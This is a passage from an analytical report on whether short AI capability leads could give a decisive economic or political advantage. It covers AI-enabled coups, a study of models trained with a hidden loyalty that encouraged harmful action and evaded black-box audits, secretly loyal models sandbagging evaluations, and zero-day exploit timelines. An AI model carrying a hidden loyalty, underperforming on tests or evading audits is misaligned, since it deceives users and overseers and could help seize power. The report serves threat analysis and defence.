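The two blocs could also lead in different things. Sytsma gives one bloc the head start in technology, deployment and hardware, but points out that China's ability to build infrastructure and use AI widely could give it an advantage without the best models. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, gives a similar result. The United States keeps a stable lead in output as long as AI is a tool for workers. Once AI produces things by itself,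 growth depends mainly on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China could narrow the gap or pull ahead.

### Evidence from earlier technologies and from AI

Historical evidence supports Sytsma's distinction between having a technology and using it widely. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. New technologies reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap widened between how intensively rich and poor countries used them. Differences in the spread and use of technology account for about 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* says that something similar may be happening with AI, because weak electricity supplies, skills and institutions keep some countries that have access to AI from using it to become more productive.

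This evidence shows that incomes can diverge while technology spreads, but not that a small lead caused the divergence. Western countries were already richer in 1820, and Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why poorer countries used new technologies less. The income gap between the two groups took 180 years to grow almost fourfold.

Recent AI history offers little evidence that hardware alone protects a lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the United States attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, while China attracted $9.3 billion. Yet the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This suggests that extra hardware did little to improve the leader's technology (a small *β* in the economic model), or that the United States wasn't yet using the hardware to put much more AI to work than China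 was.

However, thirteen months of test scores can't rule out a feedback loop that takes a decade, and AI did much less of the economy's work during those months than Sytsma assumes it eventually will. In an appendix, Sytsma considers a world where AI can't fully replace people. A decisive economic advantage is still possible in that world, but the feedback through deployment is weaker as long as human labour remains important.

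### Trade, alliances and governments

Sytsma leaves out other countries, alliances and political responses. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) covers some of them and makes its own tentative argument. If AI can do both mental and physical work, output can pay for more AI workers, which produce more output. Larger economies then grow faster, and an initial lead widens.

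Smaller economies can outgrow a larger one by trading with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all countries got the technology at the same time, the others could outgrow it this way. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined. Forethought thinks AI could plausibly lift the United States above that level, and notes that the United States and its allies together are already above it. Sytsma's model leaves out alliances, so it could understate either side's strength, depending on which side other countries join.

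Diffusion is the objection that Forethought takes most seriously. AI that replaces office workers is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad. Their AI might, for example, show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the new industries would then grow in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales, and the companies might lose those customers to Chinese competitors.

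Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group that had taken over the government in a coup might make that effort. Its economic dominance would then result from political power, which it would have had to seize before the AI lead produced the economic gains.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects diffusion to be much weaker because, once AI systems replace the human researchers who know a company's secrets, there will be no employees left to leak them and nowhere to place a human spy. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough head start in an intelligence explosion ("Years definitely, months maybe") if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.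 If the commenter is right about diffusion, more than a quarter of the leader's software advantage might survive. But the argument covers only leaks, and other countries can still use a company's AI if the company sells it to them.

A leader could also use a temporary advantage to take something that others can't copy. Forethought's example is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world economic output might claim most of that energy while it was ahead and keep it after others caught up in technology.

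Forethought considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To own more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world, the company would have to double its holdings every month. Forethought expected the doubling time soon after human-level AI to be about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later called success more plausible if a software intelligence explosion came first, since far more capable AI might design factories that reproduce much faster. The government would also have strong security reasons to intervene during those nine months, and the company would have to prevent it from doing so.

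## Taking control of a state from within

A company that tried to outgrow the world economy in nine months would have to stop its own government from intervening. Taking over that government would solve the problem and might be easier, because soldiers and officials mostly obey whoever they believe is in charge.

In *Coup d'État*, the strategist Luttwak (2016) defines a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus". The plotters then use that segment to cut the government off from the rest of the state.

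In a *military coup*, officers use troops to replace a country's leaders suddenly and illegally. In an *executive coup*, a head of state weakens the courts and the legislature until nobody can restrain him. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, discusses both in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025. His best example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but it is hard to say exactly when it changed.

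### Why a small force can win

Officers caught up in a coup often care more about which side will win than about which side is right. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Singh, draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. Officers defend the government if they expect their colleagues to, even if most of them dislike it, and accept the plotters if they expect their colleagues to do that instead. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that people at the scene of a coup can't easily tell which side is winning, and that choosing the wrong one is extremely dangerous.

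Davidson uses this theory to explain how a minority can win. A rebellious tenth of an army will lose if everyone knows that two-thirds of the army supports the government, but it may win without a fight if each of those loyal soldiers suspects that the others have already changed sides. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

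The stronger side can lose by the same logic. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) writes that the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but that Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that hardly anyone supported the coup. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

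Orbach, a historian reviewing Singh's book, thinks Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data start in 1950. In 1936, for example, junior Japanese officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo and had some sympathy among senior generals, until the emperor, whom few soldiers would defy because they considered him divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down.

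In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, a tactic that follows from Singh's theory. But the president reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Convincing a whole country that a coup has succeeded is hard when people have many sources of news. This protection could weaken if most officers came to rely on a single AI adviser. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters take control of such an adviser and use it to tell all military staff at once that the army supports the coup.

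### Days to act and longer to prepare

The two coup attempts that Orbach describes in detail both failed within days. German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in the early afternoon of 20 July 1944, and by late afternoon some of their supporters were deserting them. In Tokyo, the army as a whole turned against the rebels on the third and fourth days. Two failed attempts don't show how long coups usually last, but plotters have a strong reason to hurry, because their claim to have won becomes less believable the longer the old government keeps working.

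In the condition *P* + *A* < *L*, the action *A* may therefore take only days, but the preparation *P* takes longer. Luttwak argues that even an overnight coup requires the plotters to agree beforehand on who will do what and who will get which job afterwards. The government's informers may hear of the plot during these negotiations, which is why vulnerable rulers spy on their own armed forces.

However, recruiting counts towards *P* only if it needs the AI capability. AI could also do some of the work that plotters now need accomplices for, leaving fewer people who might inform on them.

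Plotters who win the first few days may still lose power soon after. Luttwak thinks someone could carry out a coup in Britain but probably couldn't stay in power for long, because officials and the public understand where a government's authority comes from and would act to restore a legitimate one. He makes an exception for countries weakened by a severe economic crisis, a long and unsuccessful war or chronic political instability. France had been through twenty years of warfare by 1958, when the threat of drastic action by its army in Algeria helped bring Charles de Gaulle back to power on his own terms.

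### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that replace soldiers. One danger is that such AI would replace the people who can refuse an order. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and an American president attempting a coup would have to rely on troops who are loyal to the Constitution. A robot army would obey whomever it was designed to obey.

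On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a possible scenario in which tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president says that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough support to prevail. He doesn't need a superhuman adviser in this scenario because "the strategy was just quite obvious". Davidson thinks the arrangement might be legal under the wording of current law, although it would go against the Constitution's intent.

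Nobody in the story has a capability lead. The president's opponents may have equally good models, but they can't install them on the army's robots. The president needs authority over systems the state has already deployed, and he would have it whether rival companies were three months behind or level. This is the clearest counterexample to the thesis that concentrated AI capability becomes dangerous only when its spread slows down.

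Davidson suggests that the leader could need to control only a tenth of the military's AI systems if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. So designing military AI to stand aside when the law is unclear isn't enough to make it safe, because a small loyal force could then win unopposed.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve its users and obey the law but secretly advances one person's interests. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the most likely people to create such a system. Once AI does most of the development work, few employees may be left to notice a hidden loyalty, and each compromised generation of AI could pass it on to the next. Years later, an army might unknowingly deploy systems that inherited it.

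The loyalty has to go undetected by anyone who inspects the system. Forethought says auditors might miss it because their own AI may be weaker than the company's, or because the company may not give them enough access.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much access matters. They gave three small open-weight models a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. In about 70% of test conversations where a user held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. In other conversations, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

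Some auditors could only talk to the models and didn't know which politician the models favoured. None of five standard methods revealed the loyalty to them, even when they knew the circumstances that brought it out. Knowing the politician's name helped a little, but the best method still succeeded in at most 17% of attempts. Inspecting the training data worked much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 could pick out suspicious examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though it became less precise as that share fell.

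These auditors had capable AI. The Claude models that helped with the study were far stronger than the models being examined. The auditors failed because they couldn't see how those models had been trained. Plotters who can limit what auditors see may therefore need little or no capability lead, and auditors with full access might make up for having weaker AI. The experiment can't show whether inspecting the training data would also expose a loyalty designed by superhuman AI.

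Where a lead is necessary, it only has to last until the system passes inspection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is eight months ahead of its auditors and takes three months to hide a loyalty in a model and get it through their tests. The army then spends three years deploying the model's successors. The auditors will have caught up long before anyone uses the loyalty, but the plot can still succeed unless somebody inspects the systems again.

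Davidson told AXRP that people plotting to install a hidden loyalty would worry about that second inspection, because a researcher might discover a new test five years later, run it on a stored copy and expose the scheme. Training records could also reveal it. He suspects that for most of an intelligence explosion, a company considering a hidden loyalty would conclude that it might get caught. A head of state who openly demands obedient systems does not face this risk.

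Davidson also doubts that an army would hand its weapons directly to a general-purpose model. A company would instead have to make hundreds of specialised systems secretly controllable while contractors reviewed the designs and the military looked for foreign spies. He thinks this might be impossible. *AI Integrity* (2026) likewise puts sophisticated hidden loyalties among the harder attacks to carry out. But it warns that executives "may face unprecedented temptation" when AI capabilities jump suddenly, which is also when their lead over auditors would be greatest.

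### Exclusive access

When only a few people can use the strongest AI, they can use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons while their opponents have nothing comparable. A plot that relies on this advantage needs the lead to last as long as the plot does. If the opponents get equally good AI halfway through and have time to use it, they can look for the plot and counter it.

Forethought's most extreme example is a secret military build-up. In it, a company automates its own research and then much other work, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the company's chief executive has the robots make small drones that overpower the country's leaders. Forethought expects AI from one project to do more thinking about military technology in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

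Faster thinking doesn't speed up factory construction by the same amount. If physical capital takes about a year to double, as Forethought expected, the industrial buildup would take longer than a lead of a few months. But controlling one capital city takes far less equipment than dominating the world economy, and a company might already own suitable factories when its lead began.

Asked on the AXRP podcast whether a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access to better AI alone, Davidson said this was "a lot less clear". He expects that such a leader would mainly use the better AI to get AI systems loyal to them into the army, openly or in secret. Short leads are therefore more dangerous than they look, because a leader who couldn't complete a coup in five months might still use that time to win control over the army's AI, and wouldn't have to stay ahead after that.

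A lead in coding doesn't automatically bring the skills needed to take control of a state from within. Davidson cited studies suggesting that AI was already about as persuasive as the best people, but he expected skill at political strategy to come later than skill at coding and mathematics, because developers can check a program automatically but can't quickly find out whether a political plan works.

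| Route | What gives the plotters their advantage | When they need a capability lead |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | Authority over systems the state has deployed | Never, though a lead could help them gain the authority |
| Hidden loyalty | Control over systems that others trust | Until the system passes inspection, unless they can keep auditors from seeing enough |
| Exclusive access | Better AI than anyone who could stop them | From the start of preparation until they have taken power |

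### Whether a few months are enough

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and all but the secret build-up require the armed forces to deploy autonomous systems first. Armies usually take years to order, test and introduce major new equipment, so a company with a five-month lead can't wait for them. This is a good argument while human soldiers do most of the fighting, as they still do in 2026. It stops being one after autonomous systems are in service, because a company that then gained a lead in hacking would not have to wait for deployment.

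Plotters also need people to help them or keep quiet. Forethought acknowledges that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because of the technical work involved. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. He suggested this was because soldiers have to operate the weapons and several manufacturers would have to conspire. Advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers. It could also leave an army with only one important supplier, but a government can prevent that.

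Domestic competitors are another obstacle, because a company plotting alone might soon face a rival with equally capable AI. Davidson points out that two companies could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties. But a competitor's model helps only if someone with authority lets it examine the right systems, and it gives no protection against a president who openly commands the army's robots.

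A crisis could remove several of these obstacles at once. Forethought thinks a government facing war might rush AI into its armed forces without adequate safeguards, and that a pandemic or political unrest might lead it to use emergency powers. Luttwak lists war and economic collapse among the conditions that make stable countries vulnerable. An emergency could therefore speed up deployment and also weaken the people who would normally resist a coup.

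Outsiders may not know that anyone has a lead. Forethought's April 2025 report noted that companies didn't have to disclose what their internal models could do. A secretly loyal model could even deliberately do badly on tests. Competitors and officials might then believe that a company was two months ahead when it was a year ahead, and see no reason to hurry.

The plotters' lead over courts, legislators and police can also be much longer than their lead over competitors. Even after a model is released, these institutions may have to wait for funding and security approval before they can use it. Forethought also expects companies to keep the most dangerous capabilities off the market for a long time.

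A few months could be enough to complete a coup if the army's AI was already in place, or to hide a loyalty in an AI system for someone to use much later. That would probably not be enough time to automate an army and take over a stable democracy from scratch, unless AI was making research and manufacturing far faster than they are now.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He reasoned that a coup would require perhaps two unlikely steps, such as an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the technical scheme then working. If each has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher, since either a company or a president could attempt a coup. The estimate covers every route, including those that need no lead, so it doesn't show how likely a coup is during a short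 lead.

### The argument over Mythos

Some readers of Forethought's report asked whether the restricted release of Mythos already amounted to exclusive access. Anthropic had chosen which partners could use the model, mostly for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that Mythos made some coups more plausible, because a smaller group could now disrupt important computer networks at a decisive moment. The post supports Glasswing for giving defenders a head start, but its main concern is that a private company decides which institutions may protect themselves. *the coup that arrived early* is more critical. It argues that exclusive access is dangerous even if nobody has bad intentions, and that Glasswing is "precisely that", with selective disclosure and a closed network instead of the open oversight Forethought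 had asked for.

Forethought's recommendations partly support Anthropic. Forethought advises developers to give strong hacking tools to those who secure critical systems before giving them to others. But it also calls for several independent parties to monitor how the defenders use the tools, and the criticism of Glasswing is stronger on this point.

Mythos alone was far from making a coup possible. The coup by hacking that Forethought describes would require an army of autonomous systems that could be hacked, and open-weight developers were only months behind. The precedent matters more, because if a company alone can choose who gets its strongest model, it could give a later, more capable one to a few powerful people before anyone else knew what that model could do.

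### Shared access, disclosure and several suppliers

Forethought proposes sharing AI capabilities more widely, but not all of them with everyone, since terrorists and hostile states could misuse some.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political strategy and general office work | The public where possible, and otherwise a wide group including auditors and all political parties |
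| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | The company's employees and its auditors |
| Weapons research | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

Sharing AI models shortens the lead over the people who could stop a coup, even if foreign rivals remain behind. It works less well if only a few people have enough chips to run the models at scale.

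Forethought also wants companies to disclose what their internal models can do and how they use their computing power. Where publication would be dangerous, it says companies should instead tell a sizeable number of employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from every major party, and let independent auditors check the information. Disclosure gives others a chance to respond before the leading company can use its advantage, though it doesn't shorten the lead.

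Using several suppliers makes it harder for one hidden loyalty or software flaw to affect a whole army. Luttwak describes a government that gave up this kind of protection. In 1977, under American pressure, South Korea merged three military security organisations into one to respond better to North Korean attacks. Two years later an assassin killed the president, and the merged organisation's commander, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power. Luttwak thinks three competing organisations would have stopped him.

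To guard against coups, military contractors need to use AI from different developers. Having several contractors isn't enough if they all design their systems with the same company's model. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's AI might operate a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. This requires at least two developers with comparable models, so close competition helps prevent coups if a government uses it.

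Forethought warns that merging the leading companies into one national project could give that project a lead of many years and leave nobody outside it with the expertise to check its work. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed national project could still be safer than the almost unregulated companies of 2025, but he would prefer several regulated companies.

A determined leader could try to abolish all these safeguards, but Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite its suppliers' contract terms on its own, and that many people would seize power only if it were easy. But sharing and disclosure do little about a leader who lawfully commands an automated army. For that case, Forethought recommends dividing command among many officers or requiring several people to approve large operations, possibly with a court that could veto unlawful orders.

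## What secret software flaws show about short-lived advantages

There is no known AI-enabled coup to study, but hacking provides a partial substitute. Intelligence agencies and criminals have long used secret software flaws, called zero-days. The advantage a zero-day gives its holder can end when someone else finds the same flaw, and researchers have measured how long this takes.

### From discovery to the last patch

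An attacker first has to find a flaw, then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to break into a system. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for RAND. The exploits came from a private group they call BUSBY, and they think a sophisticated state's collection would look similar.

Once BUSBY had a flaw to work with, it took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit. It finished 71% of its exploits within a month, but a tenth took more than 90 days. People in the business said that finding the flaw usually takes longer than writing the exploit.

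The holder can then use the exploit in secret until something puts an end to it. By March 2016, the 207 exploits stood as follows:

- 79 used flaws that were still secret, including 13 in products that no longer received updates.
- 75 used flaws that outsiders had found and made public, usually with a patch.
- 21 worked only on older versions, because developers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw.
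- 8 used flaws that BUSBY had disclosed itself.
- 24 were of uncertain status.

Researchers interviewed for the study believed that rewritten code ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did, but in BUSBY's figures, rewritten code ended 21 and rediscovery ended 75.

A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. The median time to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting is 87 days, according to Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Meanwhile, new attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. At least two groups exploited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch came out, and three more did afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

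An attacker's advantage ends at a different time for each target. Suppose the attacker finds a flaw on day 0 and has an exploit on day 22, and the software's maker releases a patch on day 150.

| Target (invented) | When it installs the patch | Days the exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 7 days after release | 135 |
| Power company | 87 days after release | 215 |
| Router whose maker has stopped updating it | Never | No limit |

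The installation delay is a real example of the defenders' delay *D*. It gives the attacker 80 more days against the power company than against the ministry.

How long a flaw lasts also varies by type of software. In a separate study, RAND found that flaws in organisations' IT infrastructure had lasted 1,115 days on average, longer than flaws in most other kinds of software.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

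Ablon and Bogart estimated that a zero-day stays secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter stayed secret for about a year and a half or less, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock of zero-days. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and about 40% over the full 14 years.

The average life and the yearly rate don't fit together well. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant risk of discovery when they calculated the average life. With that assumption, an average of 6.9 years implies that outsiders find

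1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

of the flaws each year, more than twice the reported rate. Part of the explanation is that 5.76% is a median across years, so a few bad years barely affect it. The stock also included flaws that had disappeared in rewritten code, which the calculation of average life left out. For a flaw that is still open to discovery, 13.5% is probably the better estimate.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used the records of four open-source projects to count how often two separate parties had reported the same serious flaw.

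| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's low rediscovery figures, especially the one for 90 days. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within the first month.

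Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds a flaw from a secret stock, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two reporters find the same flaw. People who report flaws for rewards may use similar tools and follow one another to promising parts of a program, and groups that build exploits may look elsewhere. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites evidence that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from those that bug hunters report. Still, much of the disagreement between the two studies disappears if RAND's yearly rate is really about 13.5%.

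Both studies miss some rediscoveries. If a second intelligence agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the rediscovery would not appear in the data. Herr and colleagues could count repeat reports only until a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that has been patched. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them.

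### Faster attacks in 2025 and 2026

These studies predate AI systems that can find serious flaws, and attackers have become much faster since. Help Net Security reports that, by Google's figures, the first attacks on a flaw came an average of 63 days after its patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024. For 2025, Google estimates an average of seven days before the patch. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers used.

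Figures from the security company Rapid7 show the same trend. In its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time for a newly disclosed flaw to reach the US government's list of flaws under attack fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 to 28.5. Rapid7 also found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026).

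If attacks start within a week and owners typically take 87 days to install the patch, many systems stay vulnerable for weeks after the flaw becomes public. The original attacker can still use the flaw, though others now can too. But defenders also know what to look for, which is a serious problem for a plotter who needs surprise.

### Whether AI makes secrets shorter

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they find. Two recent experiments give different impressions of whether AI also makes two parties more likely to find the same flaw.

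The company AISLE has used its AI scanner to find more than 280 flaws in open-source software. Its paper *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheap models could find them again by giving ten small models the source code for 95 of the flaws. The best model found 65 in four attempts. The best open-weight model found 62, and all ten models together found 85. Three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66.

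The test made the search much easier by telling the models which files to examine, usually a few hundred to a few thousand lines of code, so its results may overstate how hard it is to keep a flaw secret. Even with this help, the typical model found only 31% of the flaws in programs written in C, a language common in internet infrastructure, compared with 81% in JavaScript programs. AISLE also has an interest in showing that scanners can work without frontier models.

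The other experiment, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), gave seven models the harder task of finding flaws in the core of Windows without its source code. The strongest, Sol, found 116. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each, so each could have rediscovered at most about 16% of Sol's flaws. A Luna model found only 4, although GPT-5.6 Luna had come first in AISLE's test, so knowing where to look seems to make a large difference.

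The type of flaw probably also affects how long it stays secret. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that AI most easily finds memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program handles its memory. These flaws make the program crash or set off an automatic checker, so a model can test its guesses with almost no effort. Anyone else with a good model is likely to find the same ones. A leader might keep its flaws secret longer by choosing ones that are harder to confirm automatically. Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw that reliably lasted longer than others, but their sample was small and predates the use of AI to find flaws.

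Finding more flaws hasn't yet led to a matching number of attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that AI has so far helped vulnerability research more than exploitation. But a publicly reported flaw is a poor guide to what a secretive attacker would do, because the finder has already given up its secrecy.

### A stock of flaws over five months

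Suppose a company uses its AI lead to build up a stock of secret flaws, and needs them to stay secret for five months. Assume that each flaw faces the same constant risk, that one discovery doesn't make another more likely, and that a flaw stops being exclusive as soon as anyone else finds it. If others find a share *r* of such flaws each year, the chance that all *n* flaws stay exclusive is

(1 − *r*)^(5*n*/12).

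The table uses RAND's 5.76% as the low rate and the 21.9% for Android as the high one.

| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw stays exclusive | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| All three flaws in a three-step attack stay exclusive | 93% | 73% |
| All ten flaws in a stock stay exclusive | 78% | 36% |
| Expected number of the ten still exclusive | 9.8 | 9.0 |

At the high rate, the company will probably lose at least one of its ten flaws, but it can expect to keep nine. The loss is serious if the plan needs all ten, for example because the plotters have to shut down ten networks at once and each flaw opens a different one. If any one flaw is enough, the plan is almost certain to survive.

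Assuming constant risk overstates the company's chance of keeping its flaws exclusive, because most of the Android rediscoveries came early. Within three months, 20.2% of the flaws had been rediscovered, and within six months, 21.6% had. At those rates, one flaw has about a 79% chance of staying exclusive for five months, and ten flaws have about a 9% chance of all staying exclusive that long.

AI could make the rediscovery rate much higher. As an extreme case, suppose a rival rediscovers flaws as often as the best model did in AISLE's test, 65 times out of 95. The company would then expect to keep about three of its ten flaws, and would have a 98% chance of keeping at least one. The 98% depends heavily on the discoveries being independent, but a rival who gets a much better model may search the same programs and find most of the company's flaws in a week.

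### What carries over to an AI lead

An AI lead is like a zero-day in that its holder has to use it before others get it too. The Next Web reports that a criminal group had an AI-built exploit and planned to use it for mass attacks. Google found the flaw and worked with the software's maker to disclose it, so the group lost its advantage before using it.

Secrecy prolongs both the usefulness of an exploit and an AI lead. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, so people elsewhere knew about those flaws from the start. Seven of the nine flaws became public, after an average of 521 days. Nine cases can't prove much, but these short lives fit the idea that a flaw becomes public sooner when more people know about it. Similarly, an AI company that keeps a model in-house prevents followers from training on its outputs.

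Using a secret advantage can reveal it. An attack leaves traces that defenders can study, much as OpenAI's release of o1 showed competitors that reasoning models worked. With AI, even a hint may be enough to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who found that AI agents given only a rough idea of what a flaw was about could locate it before its patch was public.

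Using a secret flaw doesn't always reveal it. None of the exploit developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought a customer's attack had exposed a flaw their exploits relied on, though they couldn't see how customers used the exploits. A company that uses its best model only for planning may reveal even less, because nobody outside the company sees the outputs.

Access gained through a flaw can also outlast the patch, because an attacker who has broken in can install an *implant*, software that keeps the way in open. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, espionage groups try to stay in networks for a long time by targeting routers and similar equipment, which usually lack software for detecting intruders. But the median time before detection was 14 days in 2025, down from 146 in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. These figures leave out intruders nobody has caught, including the most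 successful spies.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A zero-day gives access to systems with that particular flaw, and its holder has to start again once the flaw is patched. A model can search many different systems for new flaws and write the exploits as well. Sol found 43 of its 116 Windows flaws in the last third of its run, so even if Microsoft had patched everything found earlier, an attacker using Sol would still have had new flaws to exploit.

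Once a software maker learns of a flaw, it can remove the attacker's advantage with a patch, even if it isn't good at finding flaws itself. No patch can remove an AI lead, so rivals have to build or obtain an equally capable model, and the leader may have a better one by then. An AI lead can therefore last through many individual discoveries, even though a rival may match each model within months.

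The two advantages also differ in how long they last. BUSBY's flaws stayed secret for years, but open-weight models have trailed the frontier in cyber skills by about four to seven months. A leader could use those months to collect flaws that remain secret long after followers have caught up. At the rediscovery rates of 2017, most of the flaws would remain secret that long. Whether this still works depends on how many of the same flaws followers find once they have equally good models. AISLE's test suggests they would find many and the Windows test suggests they would find few, but neither test had a follower with an equally good model search for a leader's secret flaws.

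The history of zero-days supports the view that a short lead is long enough to use for break-ins. An exploit typically takes three weeks to build, and attackers often strike before a patch exists. The argument that a short lead is too brief to matter assumes that using an advantage takes longer than followers need to catch up, which is often false for break-ins.

There is much less historical evidence that a break-in can change who governs a country. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, so many groups have had this advantage without taking over a state. The Stuxnet worm used four zero-days to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, but it didn't bring down the Iranian government. A model that could find hundreds of flaws at once would be far more useful to plotters than four zero-days, but the plotters would still need people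 or machines to obey their orders after the networks went down.

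## What those ahead in cyber capability did with their lead in 2026

Most records on secret software flaws date from before AI could find serious ones. In 2026, a few companies had models that could find them largely unaided, while almost everyone else had to wait for such models. The companies' actions in the meantime are the best evidence so far of how people use a short lead in a powerful capability.

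### Mythos for selected defenders

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners who could use it, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free usage to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Many partners had been given the model several weeks before the announcement.

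Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had survived 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these by the time of the announcement.

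Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. On 6 October it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, so in six months access had spread from about 50 organisations to anyone who met Anthropic's conditions.

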